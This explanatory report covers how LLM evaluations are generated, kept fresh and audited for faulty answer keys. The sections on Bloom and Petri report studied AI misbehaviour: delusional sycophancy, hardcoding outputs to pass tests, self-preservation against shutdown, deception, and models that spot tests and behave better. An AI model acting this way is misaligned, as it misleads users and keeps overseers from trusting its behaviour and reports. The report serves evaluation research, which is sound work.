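These correlations come from groups of models that differ widely in ability. Almost any sensible test will rank a large recent model above a small old one, and a few such pairs can raise a correlation a great deal. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that the test can help a buyer choose between two similar models. The generator may also have been trained on MMLU-Pro and partly reproduce it. Yuan and colleagues reply that their descriptions never mention MMLU-Pro and that the generated questions use noticeably different words. That makes copying less likely, but a model can draw on a set in its training data even when the prompt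 doesn't name it.

Majurski and Matuszek warned that their method was not yet suitable for testing the most capable models. Stronger question writers have since eased this problem. On the FLAME sets, the best of twelve models got 28% of the problems wrong in machine learning, 32% in corporate finance and 50% in personal finance.

### Measuring a behaviour without an answer key

None of these tools would help much with the model that gives in to doctors. The researcher in that case wants to know what the model does under pressure over several turns of conversation, and no textbook has items for this. Anthropic's tool, Bloom, produces tests of this kind. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) used it to test, among other things, delusional sycophancy, which they define as validating and worsening a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs when the model should be bringing the conversation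 back to reality or offering guidance.

The researcher begins with a seed, a configuration file that contains a description of the behaviour, any example conversations, the model for each stage and settings such as conversation length. For delusional sycophancy, the seed included two real examples, allowed five turns and specified Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage.

In the first stage, understanding, a model reads the description and the examples and writes an account of how the behaviour comes about and why it matters. The models in later stages receive this account, which keeps them on the subject and makes them less likely to refuse the work as harmful. In the second stage, ideation, a model invents scenarios, such as one involving a user convinced that they have a telepathic link with a pet. Each scenario describes the situation, the user, the instructions the tested model will receive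 and what giving in would look like.

In the third stage, rollout, a model plays the user and adapts to the replies of the model under test until that model shows the behaviour or the turns run out. If the scenario involves tools, such as an email program, the model playing the user also makes up their responses. In the fourth stage, judgment, a judge model scores every conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. It can also score other qualities, such as realism. Another model then reads the scores and summaries and writes a report on the whole suite.

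The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. In December 2025 Anthropic published rates for 16 models on four behaviours, based on three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. For delusional sycophancy, the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Kimi K2 Thinking at 2%. The four tests took a few days to design, refine and generate.

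Bloom generates new scenarios on every run, so a rate means little without the seed that produced it, and Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite the seed with the rate. Researchers can change the question by editing the seed, for example by changing its description of a user from someone who claims to be a doctor to someone who claims to be a nurse.

But the doctor test would also run into one of Bloom's limits. Gupta and colleagues recommend the tool for subjective behaviours such as flattery and bias, and advise against using it to judge whether an answer is objectively correct. A judge model can detect that the tested model changed its answer, but it needs medical knowledge to decide whether the tested model should have done so.

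### Do Bloom's rates follow the behaviour?

Nobody knows how often a given model is sycophantic, so Gupta and colleagues had no true rate to compare with Bloom's. Instead, they tested Bloom on models whose behaviour they had chosen, giving a Claude model hidden instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as treating inanimate objects as having moral worth or getting peppier as a conversation went on. For each oddity, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. The judge could not see the hidden instructions.

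In nine of the ten cases, the altered model scored clearly higher. The rate for defending objects was close to 0% in the ordinary model and about 70% in the altered one. For "hardcoding", in which a model writes code that just returns the results needed to pass the tests, the rate rose from about 39% to 86%. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored at least as high as the altered one. Gupta and colleagues then read the transcripts and concluded that the ordinary model does promote itself that much. This is plausible, but they looked for an explanation only after the test had failed to distinguish the two models.

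The experiment also gave Bloom an easier task than the one it is meant for. Gupta and colleagues used the same description of the behaviour in the altered models' instructions and in the seed, so Bloom was testing for exactly what the models had been told to do. A tendency that a model picks up in training is likely to be weaker and may not match the researcher's description of it.

To test the judges, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores were closest to theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. GPT-5 reached 0.47, o4-mini 0.27 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.23. With the same transcripts and instructions, a researcher who picked either of the last two would get scores only weakly related to human judgment.

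The ranking of judges is slightly unfair to the other companies' models, because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes that Claude models made. GPT-5 might do better with instructions tuned to it. Forty transcripts is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, the true figure for Claude Opus 4.1 could be from about 0.75 to 0.92. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with people most reliably at the two ends of the scale, which helps because the elicitation rate depends only on whether a conversation scores 7 or higher.

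Another worry is favouritism, because a Claude model wrote the scenarios, played the users and judged the replies in a comparison that Claude models won overall. Favouritism is possible, but the full results don't fit it well. On self-preservation, the tendency to resist being shut down or replaced, Claude Opus 4.1 gave itself a rate of 85%, among the worst of the 16 models.

The result also depends on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one on the ten-point scale, compared with about six points higher when the other models did. A low rate can therefore mean either that the tested model behaves well or that the simulated user failed to provoke bad behavior.

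Gupta and colleagues also varied the settings in a test of self-preferential bias, in which a model has to pick the best of several options and learns that one of them is its own. They measured how well the rankings of four Claude models agreed across settings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.66 when they changed the number of examples, 0.63 when they changed the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they changed how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting, as Anthropic had already found with a different test, but the order of the other three depended a good deal on the settings.

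### Exploring before measuring

Bloom requires the researcher to know which behaviour to look for. Anthropic's other tool, Petri, is for finding behaviours that nobody has thought to measure. The researcher describes situations, and an auditing model acts them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript on many kinds of behaviour and flags the worrying ones. The auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, or write the first words of the tested model's reply. Bloom leaves out these techniques because they would make its rates harder to interpret.

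According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, the first trials covered 14 leading models and found deception and whistleblowing. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios. Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and then Bloom to measure how common it is. Petri's transcripts can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens because the auditor steers models towards misbehaviour.

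A weakness of both tools is that everything around the tested model is invented, and the model may detect this. Gupta and colleagues found that the newer Claude models often wrote that they were probably in a test, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. In tests of whether a model cheats on coding tasks, this raised the share of realism comparisons that the audits won from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models cheated about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier results, at least for this behaviour.

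Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so Anthropic, whose models do best on Bloom's published tests, no longer controls Petri's development. Anthropic has also released an add-on called Dish that runs the tests inside the software that surrounds a model in real use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* is a new version of Bloom built on Petri's framework.

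### Who did the checking

The people who built these tools also ran the checks on them. Majurski and Matuszek read their 120 questions themselves, and the Bloom team scored its own 40 transcripts. Shashidhar et al. and Islam et al. brought in annotators and specialists but still chose the samples and set the criteria themselves. Outsiders have re-examined an early dataset written by models, but such checks are uncommon.

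A harder problem is that generated tests can be compared with human-written ones only in subjects where human-written tests exist, and researchers usually generate a test because none exists. BenchMaker's close match with MMLU-Pro is encouraging for school and university subjects, which the generator's training data covers well. It is much weaker evidence for a test of one bank's mortgage rules in Vietnamese, which the training data covers less well and for which the bank has no existing test to compare. Sordo and colleagues also had to validate their tool on existing public sets, and they found that real data remained slightly harder for the models, especially the smaller ones.

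The bank can still have someone read the questions. At the 24 minutes per problem that FLAME's specialists needed, one mortgage adviser could check 20 items in a working day. If five were faulty, the bank would know not to use the set. If all 20 were sound, up to about 14% of the remaining items could still be faulty. The set would probably be good enough for rejecting a model that fails half the questions, but not for choosing between two models three points apart.

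## The case for tests that are renewed or kept secret

A mortgage adviser can check whether a bank's twenty test questions are sound today, but if the bank then publishes them, next year's model may have trained on them. People who put secrecy or renewal first think this matters more than who wrote the questions, because an expert's question leaks as easily as one written by a language model.

The owner of an evaluation set can correct a wrong answer key at any time, but cannot remove a question from models that have trained on it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how copies of a new benchmark quickly reach code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, which makes it hard for developers to exclude them all. Even a few copies can raise a model's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie,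 2026) analyses an experiment in which researchers deliberately put test questions and answers into a model's training data. One copy of each raised the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, four copies by 7.5 and sixteen by about 21.

Even if no test items leak, fresh items are a better guide than old ones to how a model will do on next month's work, which is what a company buying the model wants to know. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) gave 19 open models 12 sets of dated items, such as patents to classify and medical abstracts to summarise. They then checked how well a model's scores on past items predicted its score on the next year's. The average error was about a third lower when they used only the latest year's score than when they averaged the scores from all earlier years.

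### Items newer than the model

Evaluators can get unseen items by using material that did not exist when the model finished training. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from three websites that hold regular programming contests. Thousands of people attempt the problems, which tends to expose unclear wording. A program copies each new problem with its contest date, difficulty rating and any tests the site makes available. Where a site keeps its tests hidden, Jain and colleagues had a language model write small programs that produce test inputs. By May 2024 they had 511 problems, with an average of 17 tests each.

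Evaluators then use only the problems that are newer than the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the developer has not published a cutoff, evaluators use the model's release date instead. They can still give the same test to two models with different cutoffs by using only problems newer than both cutoffs.

LiveBench covers more subjects. In one task, the model corrects typing errors that a program has inserted into a recent scientific abstract. In another, it puts the shuffled sentences of a new film's plot summary back in order. The original text is the answer key, so neither task needs an expert or a judge model. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024, *LiveBench*). The team publishes new questions a month after first using them, so about a sixth of the set is always private,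 but every question eventually becomes public.

Newer projects collect tasks automatically. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) describes a program that searches popular software projects for reported bugs that have since been fixed, and turns each report into a coding task. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. *SWE-rebench* (2025) draws its tasks from a similar source, and its leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well a model compresses text published after the model's cutoff, so it needs no tasks. The better a model predicts the next word, the fewer bits it needs to store the text. Almost any new writing can be used, although a model that predicts text well does not necessarily do a job well.

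Release dates protect a test set from contamination only while someone keeps adding new problems. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (November 2026) still used 131 LiveCodeBench problems from February to April 2025. A model with a 2026 cutoff could have been trained on all of them. The sample is also small, so a score of 50% has a standard error of about 4.4 points.

Renewed sets also drift in difficulty. Zhang and Stadie note that later LiveCodeBench contests are harder, so a new model tested only on recent problems can score below an older model tested on earlier ones, even if it is no worse. LiveBench's makers deliberately make it harder by dropping the easiest tasks first. White and colleagues handle this by keeping 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and running them on the new questions at each update. Scores from the same month are comparable, but comparing them with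 last year's requires a statistical method to link the versions.

### One problem, thousands of versions

A template lets researchers make new items without waiting for new material. GSM-Symbolic, a set of this kind, has 100 templates based on problems from GSM8K, a well-known collection of school arithmetic. According to *LPDS* (2026), each template specifies variables, constraints on their values and a step-by-step solution. Here is an invented one:

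> [Name] packs [boxes] boxes with [count] [objects] each. On the way to the market, [broken] of the [objects] break. [Name] sells the rest for [price] euros apiece. How many euros does [Name] receive?

The answer is (boxes × count − broken) × price. The template also needs the constraint that "broken" is smaller than boxes × count, or the seller could end up with a negative number of cups. A program fills in the blanks and calculates the answer:

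| | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| Name and objects | Amira, cups | Tomás, lamps |
| Packed | 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 × 8 = 56 |
| Broken | 3 | 10 |
| Price | 5 euros | 12 euros |
| Answer | (24 − 3) × 5 = 105 | (56 − 10) × 12 = 552 |

A model that has memorised the answer "105" will get the second version of the question wrong. With ten possible values for each of the four numbers, the template has up to 10,000 versions, even if the names and objects stay the same.

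A mistake in a template can spoil every question generated from it. For *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a version in 15 languages, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate the templates and adapt currencies, units and cultural references. The team then had Claude Opus 4.8 answer 20 questions from each template and reviewed every template on which it made a mistake. One template asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, and both "25 percentage points" and "200 percent" were defensible answers. The team added a phrase asking for percentage points, which fixed every question generated from that template.

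Drawing more versions of each template adds less information than adding new problems. If a model always solves 70 of 100 templates and always fails the other 30, drawing each one 20 times produces 2,000 items, but the standard error is still about 4.6 points, the same as for 100 items, whereas for 2,000 unrelated items it would be about 1.0. Some problems also can't be turned into templates. *VAR-MATH* (2025) could convert only 24 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

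Critics object that templates change only the surface of a problem, which is true of simple templates. Amira's cups and Tomás's lamps need the same three steps, and a model that has learned those steps can solve every version. GSM-Symbolic's templates are public, so a developer could generate unlimited practice problems from them. Some newer templates also vary the reasoning. In *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, 92 of the 150 templates lead to different sequences of equations depending on the draw.

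*MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic so that memorised sums should give wrong answers. But in 400 of its 2,025 questions, the altered rule gave the ordinary answer. With no examples of the new rule, the model Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8% on the full set and zero once those 400 questions were removed. With 512 examples, it scored 44.1% on the remaining questions. The test does defeat memorisation, but it measures something closer to learning an unfamiliar rule than to doing arithmetic.

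### Markers, encryption and licences

Makers of a fixed, published set can still try to keep it out of training data by putting a canary string in every file. This is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, so developers can search their training data for it and delete any file that contains it. The method works only if developers run the search and copies of the questions keep the string. Someone who pastes a single question into a forum will probably leave it out. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for coding agents, combines optional canary strings with periodic new versions, and acknowledges that new versions reduce exposure after release but do not eliminate it.

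Encryption gives some protection against careless collection. If the owner publishes an encrypted file with the password beside it, an automatic crawler collects only unreadable text, while a researcher can unlock the file in seconds. The protection fails if anyone posts the unlocked text, and it doesn't stop a developer who wants to cheat, because the password is public.

A licence can forbid people to train on the items or republish them. To enforce it, the owner has to discover a breach, which is hard when companies keep their training data private, and then be willing to go to court. *Position* (2026) reports that LiveBench's makers release its code and data under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use, so they do not rely on such restrictions.

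These measures mainly help developers who want to avoid contamination. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose something stronger, a published item that a model can answer but not train on. When a model reads a question, it calculates and stores intermediate results, which it then uses to write the answer. The test's owner would publish only those stored results, without the words that training requires. The results differ from model to model, so an evaluator would have to translate them for each new model, which requires access to its inner workings. An evaluator could probably also recover the question by asking the model to repeat it. The proposal is only a research programme so far. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, uses the simpler approach of keeping its test set private and publishing a leaderboard and a few examples.

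### Bringing the model to the test

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, applies the same idea across many fields. A data provider submits a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. A model provider submits a model, and NIST runs it on the data in a closed environment. NIST treats both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. It then publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty.

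This also makes it possible to test models on data that should never be public. A hospital, for instance, could find out how well several models read its patients' scans without publishing the scans or building its own testing system.

The programme is still tiny. In its road map, NIST (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and an eventual aim of hundreds of tasks. All three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's announcement (2026). NIST warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can decline to take part.

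A test is harder to keep secret when the model runs only on its developer's servers. An evaluator who sends questions there reveals them to the developer, and has to rely on the developer's promise not to keep them or train on them.

Keeping questions secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Epoch AI has made only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems public and normally reports scores on the private ones. The errors it corrected in 42% of the problems came to light about 19 months after the set's release, and few people outside Epoch and OpenAI could have found them sooner. Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are public, had at least two outside audits. Publishing questions after a delay, as LiveBench does, is a good compromise, but the owner needs a steady supply of replacements, and a problem that takes a mathematician days to solve is expensive to replace.

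### When a funder has the answers

FrontierMath shows that calling a test set "private" can leave it unclear who may use it. When OpenAI presented its model o3 in December 2024, it reported a score of just over 25% on the set, where earlier models had scored below 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's funding of the set was not disclosed until the day of the presentation. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep their problems confidential, and most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder.

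OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Even if it kept that promise, access could have helped, because a developer can use the problems to choose between versions of a model or to decide what kind of practice problems to collect. Outsiders had no good way to rule out such an advantage, though this doesn't mean that the o3 score was false.

As a remedy, Epoch withheld 50 solutions, but this is a fairly weak barrier because OpenAI has the questions and can pay mathematicians to answer them. Epoch was stricter with Tier 4, the hardest problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Those figures predate the June 2026 revision, which removed some problems.

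A large gap between a model's scores on the group of 28 and the group of 20 would be suspicious. But if a model could solve half of each group, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of about 15 points, so only a very large gap would be distinguishable from chance.

Epoch AI may test any company's models on the commissioned problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI can therefore study most of the questions on which Epoch ranks its rivals, while the rivals need OpenAI's permission to see them. A regulator would find it easier to defend a ranking based on a test set that NIST controls.

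### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems has no answers for a funder to leak. FrontierMath: Open Problems is such a test, but its answers are checked by programs, so it can only include problems whose solution is a concrete object such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) also point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that some of the objects may not exist, in which case no model can succeed. Epoch estimates that this is true of 10 to 40% of its Open Problems.

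The newer set avoids both difficulties by asking for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The problems are among the many hundreds posed by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair item.

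A program called Comparator grades the model's proof. It uses a trusted copy of the conjecture to check that the proof is of exactly that statement, with no extra assumptions or altered definitions. It then has Lean recheck the whole proof in isolation from the computer on which the model worked. The main remaining risk is that the Lean version of a conjecture does not match the original. Fifty of the 68 Lean versions came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warns that errors may remain.

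Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can use an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought its total to five at a cost of more than $220,000. Only the first two count towards its score.

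Those scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model has to find an argument and then translate it into Lean. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that the written proof could cite.

Open problems can be solved, however, and later models can then train on the solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch's answer is to drop any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. That would leave 51 problems for a model trained on all 17 solutions. Those 51 are probably harder on average than the original 68, so a score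 on them would be comparable with a September score only if Epoch recalculated the earlier models' scores on the same 51.

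## Are the questions, answer keys and graders correct?

Even a new, secret evaluation set written by professors can mark right answers as wrong. In 2026, several groups rechecked sets that laboratories had used for a year or more and found many faults that earlier reviewers had missed.

Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts faults into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading mistakes, such as rejecting "4.00" when the answer key has "4". In a coding set, the hidden tests serve as both answer key and grader, so one badly written test can make an item invalid.

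### Tests that reject good code

SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, a set of repairs to public software projects. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers working independently on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault that an engineer flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

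That percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faults are more common. (In one set of questions about images, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found disputed answers in 13% of all questions but in 53% of those that every model failed.) Even if the other 362 tasks had no faults, the 82 faulty ones would be 16.4% of the 500. The true share is probably higher. Since o3 solved those 362 reliably, their tests must accept at least some good repairs, but some may also accept bad ones, which a search among failures would not find.

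In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests were too strict. One task is to fix a program that draws diagrams of Python code but ignores the labels that give each variable's data type. The original programmers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The instructions don't mention that name, but the tests try to load the function by name, so a working fix fails if it uses a different name.

In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that were not in the instructions. One of these tasks comes from SymPy, a mathematics package whose programmers fixed three separate problems with one function in a single change. The task's instructions describe only one of the problems, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models fix that problem correctly and then fail the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

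The engineers in 2024 probably missed these faults because the tests fit the original repair, so someone who compares the two sees nothing wrong. The faults appear only when another programmer writes a different repair that is also correct.

If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the best models seemed to have few sound tasks left to solve. But some models pass tasks that should be nearly impossible, apparently because they remember the original repairs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks.

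### Agents that run the task

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well and published the results in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the procedure, which covered the set's 731 public tasks:

1. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks that looked broken.
2. Investigator agents, built on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, examined each flagged task inside a working copy of the software. They ran the tests, read the surrounding code and studied how earlier attempts had failed.
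3. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment.
4. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis.

Vague instructions are not always a fault, because the surrounding code can show what is required. If every function in a project reports errors the same way, a good programmer will follow that pattern without being told. An agent that can read the project can tell such an implied requirement from one that nobody could have guessed.

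The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) to be broken, and the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the set five months after making it.

The two counts differed most on tests that check too little, so that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Both counts probably leave out some broken tasks, because neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

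Scores on the set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'. So the best model must have passed at least 56 tasks that the agents and the researcher considered broken. Some of those tasks probably had tests that were too lax. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement.

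OpenAI has an interest in what these audits find, because its models look better if faulty tests caused their failures. But both findings were also embarrassing for OpenAI, which had built SWE-bench Verified and publicly recommended SWE-bench Pro. It also reported the faults that inflate scores.

### Trying wrong solutions

Tests that check too little are hard to notice from the scores, because nobody complains about a pass. To look for them, an auditor can submit solutions that should fail. Programmers call this mutation testing when they do it systematically:

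1. Run the tests on the original, unrepaired program. At least one should fail.
2. Run them on the reference solution. All should pass.
3. Break the reference solution in one small way and run the tests again. If they all pass, a test is missing.
4. Repeat with other small breaks, and with lazy solutions that a model might try, such as code that returns only the values the tests expect.

The invented hotel program, which counts the nights between two dates, had three tests, for stays in March, from January to February and from April to May. A repair that converts each date to its day of the year and subtracts the arrival from the departure would pass all three. But for a guest who arrives on 30 December in a non-leap year and leaves on 2 January, it would return −362 nights, so the item needs a fourth test for a stay that crosses into a new year.

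An auditor can also submit correct solutions that differ from the reference. If one of them fails, either the tests are too strict or the instructions leave something out. This check would have exposed the `get_annotation` problem. Auditors do something similar when they read through failed attempts by strong models.

Neither check proves that the tests are right, because the auditor has to think of a mistake before checking for it, and a model under test may find one that nobody thought of.

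### Forty-two percent of FrontierMath

FrontierMath's problems passed expert review, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review of a random sample that about one in 20 needed correction. At that rate, about 18 of the original 350 problems would have needed correction.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid, but it held back new scores until people had thoroughly reviewed them. A month later it released the corrected version:

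| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The final count of 147 was higher than the first round of flags, so the human review did more than throw out false alarms. Most of the problems were worth keeping, and Epoch AI removed only 12 outright. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

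Epoch also reports that every model scored higher on the corrected version, while the ranking stayed much the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 of the old version, the best result in its comparison. Only about 57% of those problems were free of known errors. If the faulty problems were all impossible to get right, the maximum score was about 57%, and GPT-5.5 Pro had solved roughly nine in ten of the sound problems.

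On the corrected version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, had scored 43.8% and 22.9% on the old version. Both the better model and the better set contributed to the rise, and separating their effects would require scores for the same model on both versions.

### The answers to Humanity's Last Exam

The research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that nearly 29% of the answers were wrong (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Scale AI, one of the exam's two makers, then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

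The difference between 18% and 29% depends partly on what counts as an error. Published papers often contradict one another, so an answer that conflicts with some of them may still be defensible. But 18% is high for an exam on which the best models score about half the marks or more.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 99 physics questions from the exam that have exact answers and need several steps of reasoning. In 16 of them, the exam's answer was wrong or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one good answer. One question about metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no marks even if its reasoning is perfect.

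According to The Decoder, the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Specialists who solved the FLAME problems needed about 24 minutes each.

*HLE-Verified* reports that revising the exam raised the scores of seven models by an average of 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Models also tended to be confident on the faulty items. Auditors can therefore look for errors by checking items where a model is very confident in an answer that doesn't match the key, since the model may be right.

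### When every model disagrees with the key

The most trustworthy way to check an answer key is to have an expert solve each question without seeing the key, compare the two answers, and have a second expert review any disagreement. This is slow. MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions according to Truong, so one pass by one person at five minutes per question would take nearly 1,200 hours.

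*Are We Done with MMLU?* reports a manual check of 5,700 MMLU questions, an average of 100 per subject, published as MMLU-Redux. It found errors in 57% of the virology questions checked. This may explain why most models had scored higher on YourBench's generated virology questions than on MMLU's.

A cheaper method is to run several strong models on the whole set and have experts check only the questions on which all the models choose the same answer and the key has a different one. In a preprint of 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder applied this method to 5,406 MMLU questions, using 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026).

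In 69 cases, all 12 models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and for the other, experts chose an option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

One of the 63 questions asks what happens to American net exports and gross domestic product (GDP) when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

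The models' answers were very reliable when unanimous, but they were unanimous too rarely to find most of the errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among the same questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys. This check alone would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

These numbers also give a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The check found 40% of the errors that people had found. If it found 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply a total of about 158. People and models together have found 114, which would leave about 44 undiscovered. The true number may be higher, since the errors that people spotted are probably easier for models to find too.

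### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

In most of the 51 missed cases, at least one model presumably chose the wrong answer given in the key, or the models split among several answers. A looser rule, such as requiring only eight of 12 models to agree, would catch more of these cases but raise more false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions, found 94 questions where none of 12 models chose the key's answer and at least eight agreed on the same alternative. The auditors upheld a complaint about the key or the question in 59 of the 94. The other 35 were false alarms in which the models had apparently made the same mistake.

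The audit used a more careful method than counting votes. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 had solved. The three groups were in random order, and Claude didn't know which group a question came from or see any model's answer. It chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer was told to defend the key, and a flag stood only if that reviewer also rejected the key. Of Claude's 136 flags, 125 stood.

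Flags were upheld for 60 of the 445 questions on which leading models disagreed. Of these 60, 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and 15 had a second answer that was just as defensible as the key. The key was simply wrong in only four and out of date in two. A rule that flags questions only when models agree will miss many ambiguous ones, because ambiguity can make models disagree.

Models can all make the same error because they learn from outdated documents, which often stay online after the publisher corrects them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions whose answers changed after an official correction, most of them from sources such as EU law, internet standards and scientific papers. Five models answered the questions without access to the documents. When they gave either the outdated or the corrected answer, it was the outdated one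 45% of the time. On three questions, all five models gave the outdated answer.

One of those three concerns an EU regulation on plastics that touch food. The originally published text implied that a certain test was not mandatory, and the corrected text makes it mandatory. If an evaluation set had used the original text, its key would be wrong, but all five models' answers would match it, so the check would not flag the error. If the set had used the corrected text, all five models' answers would contradict a correct key.

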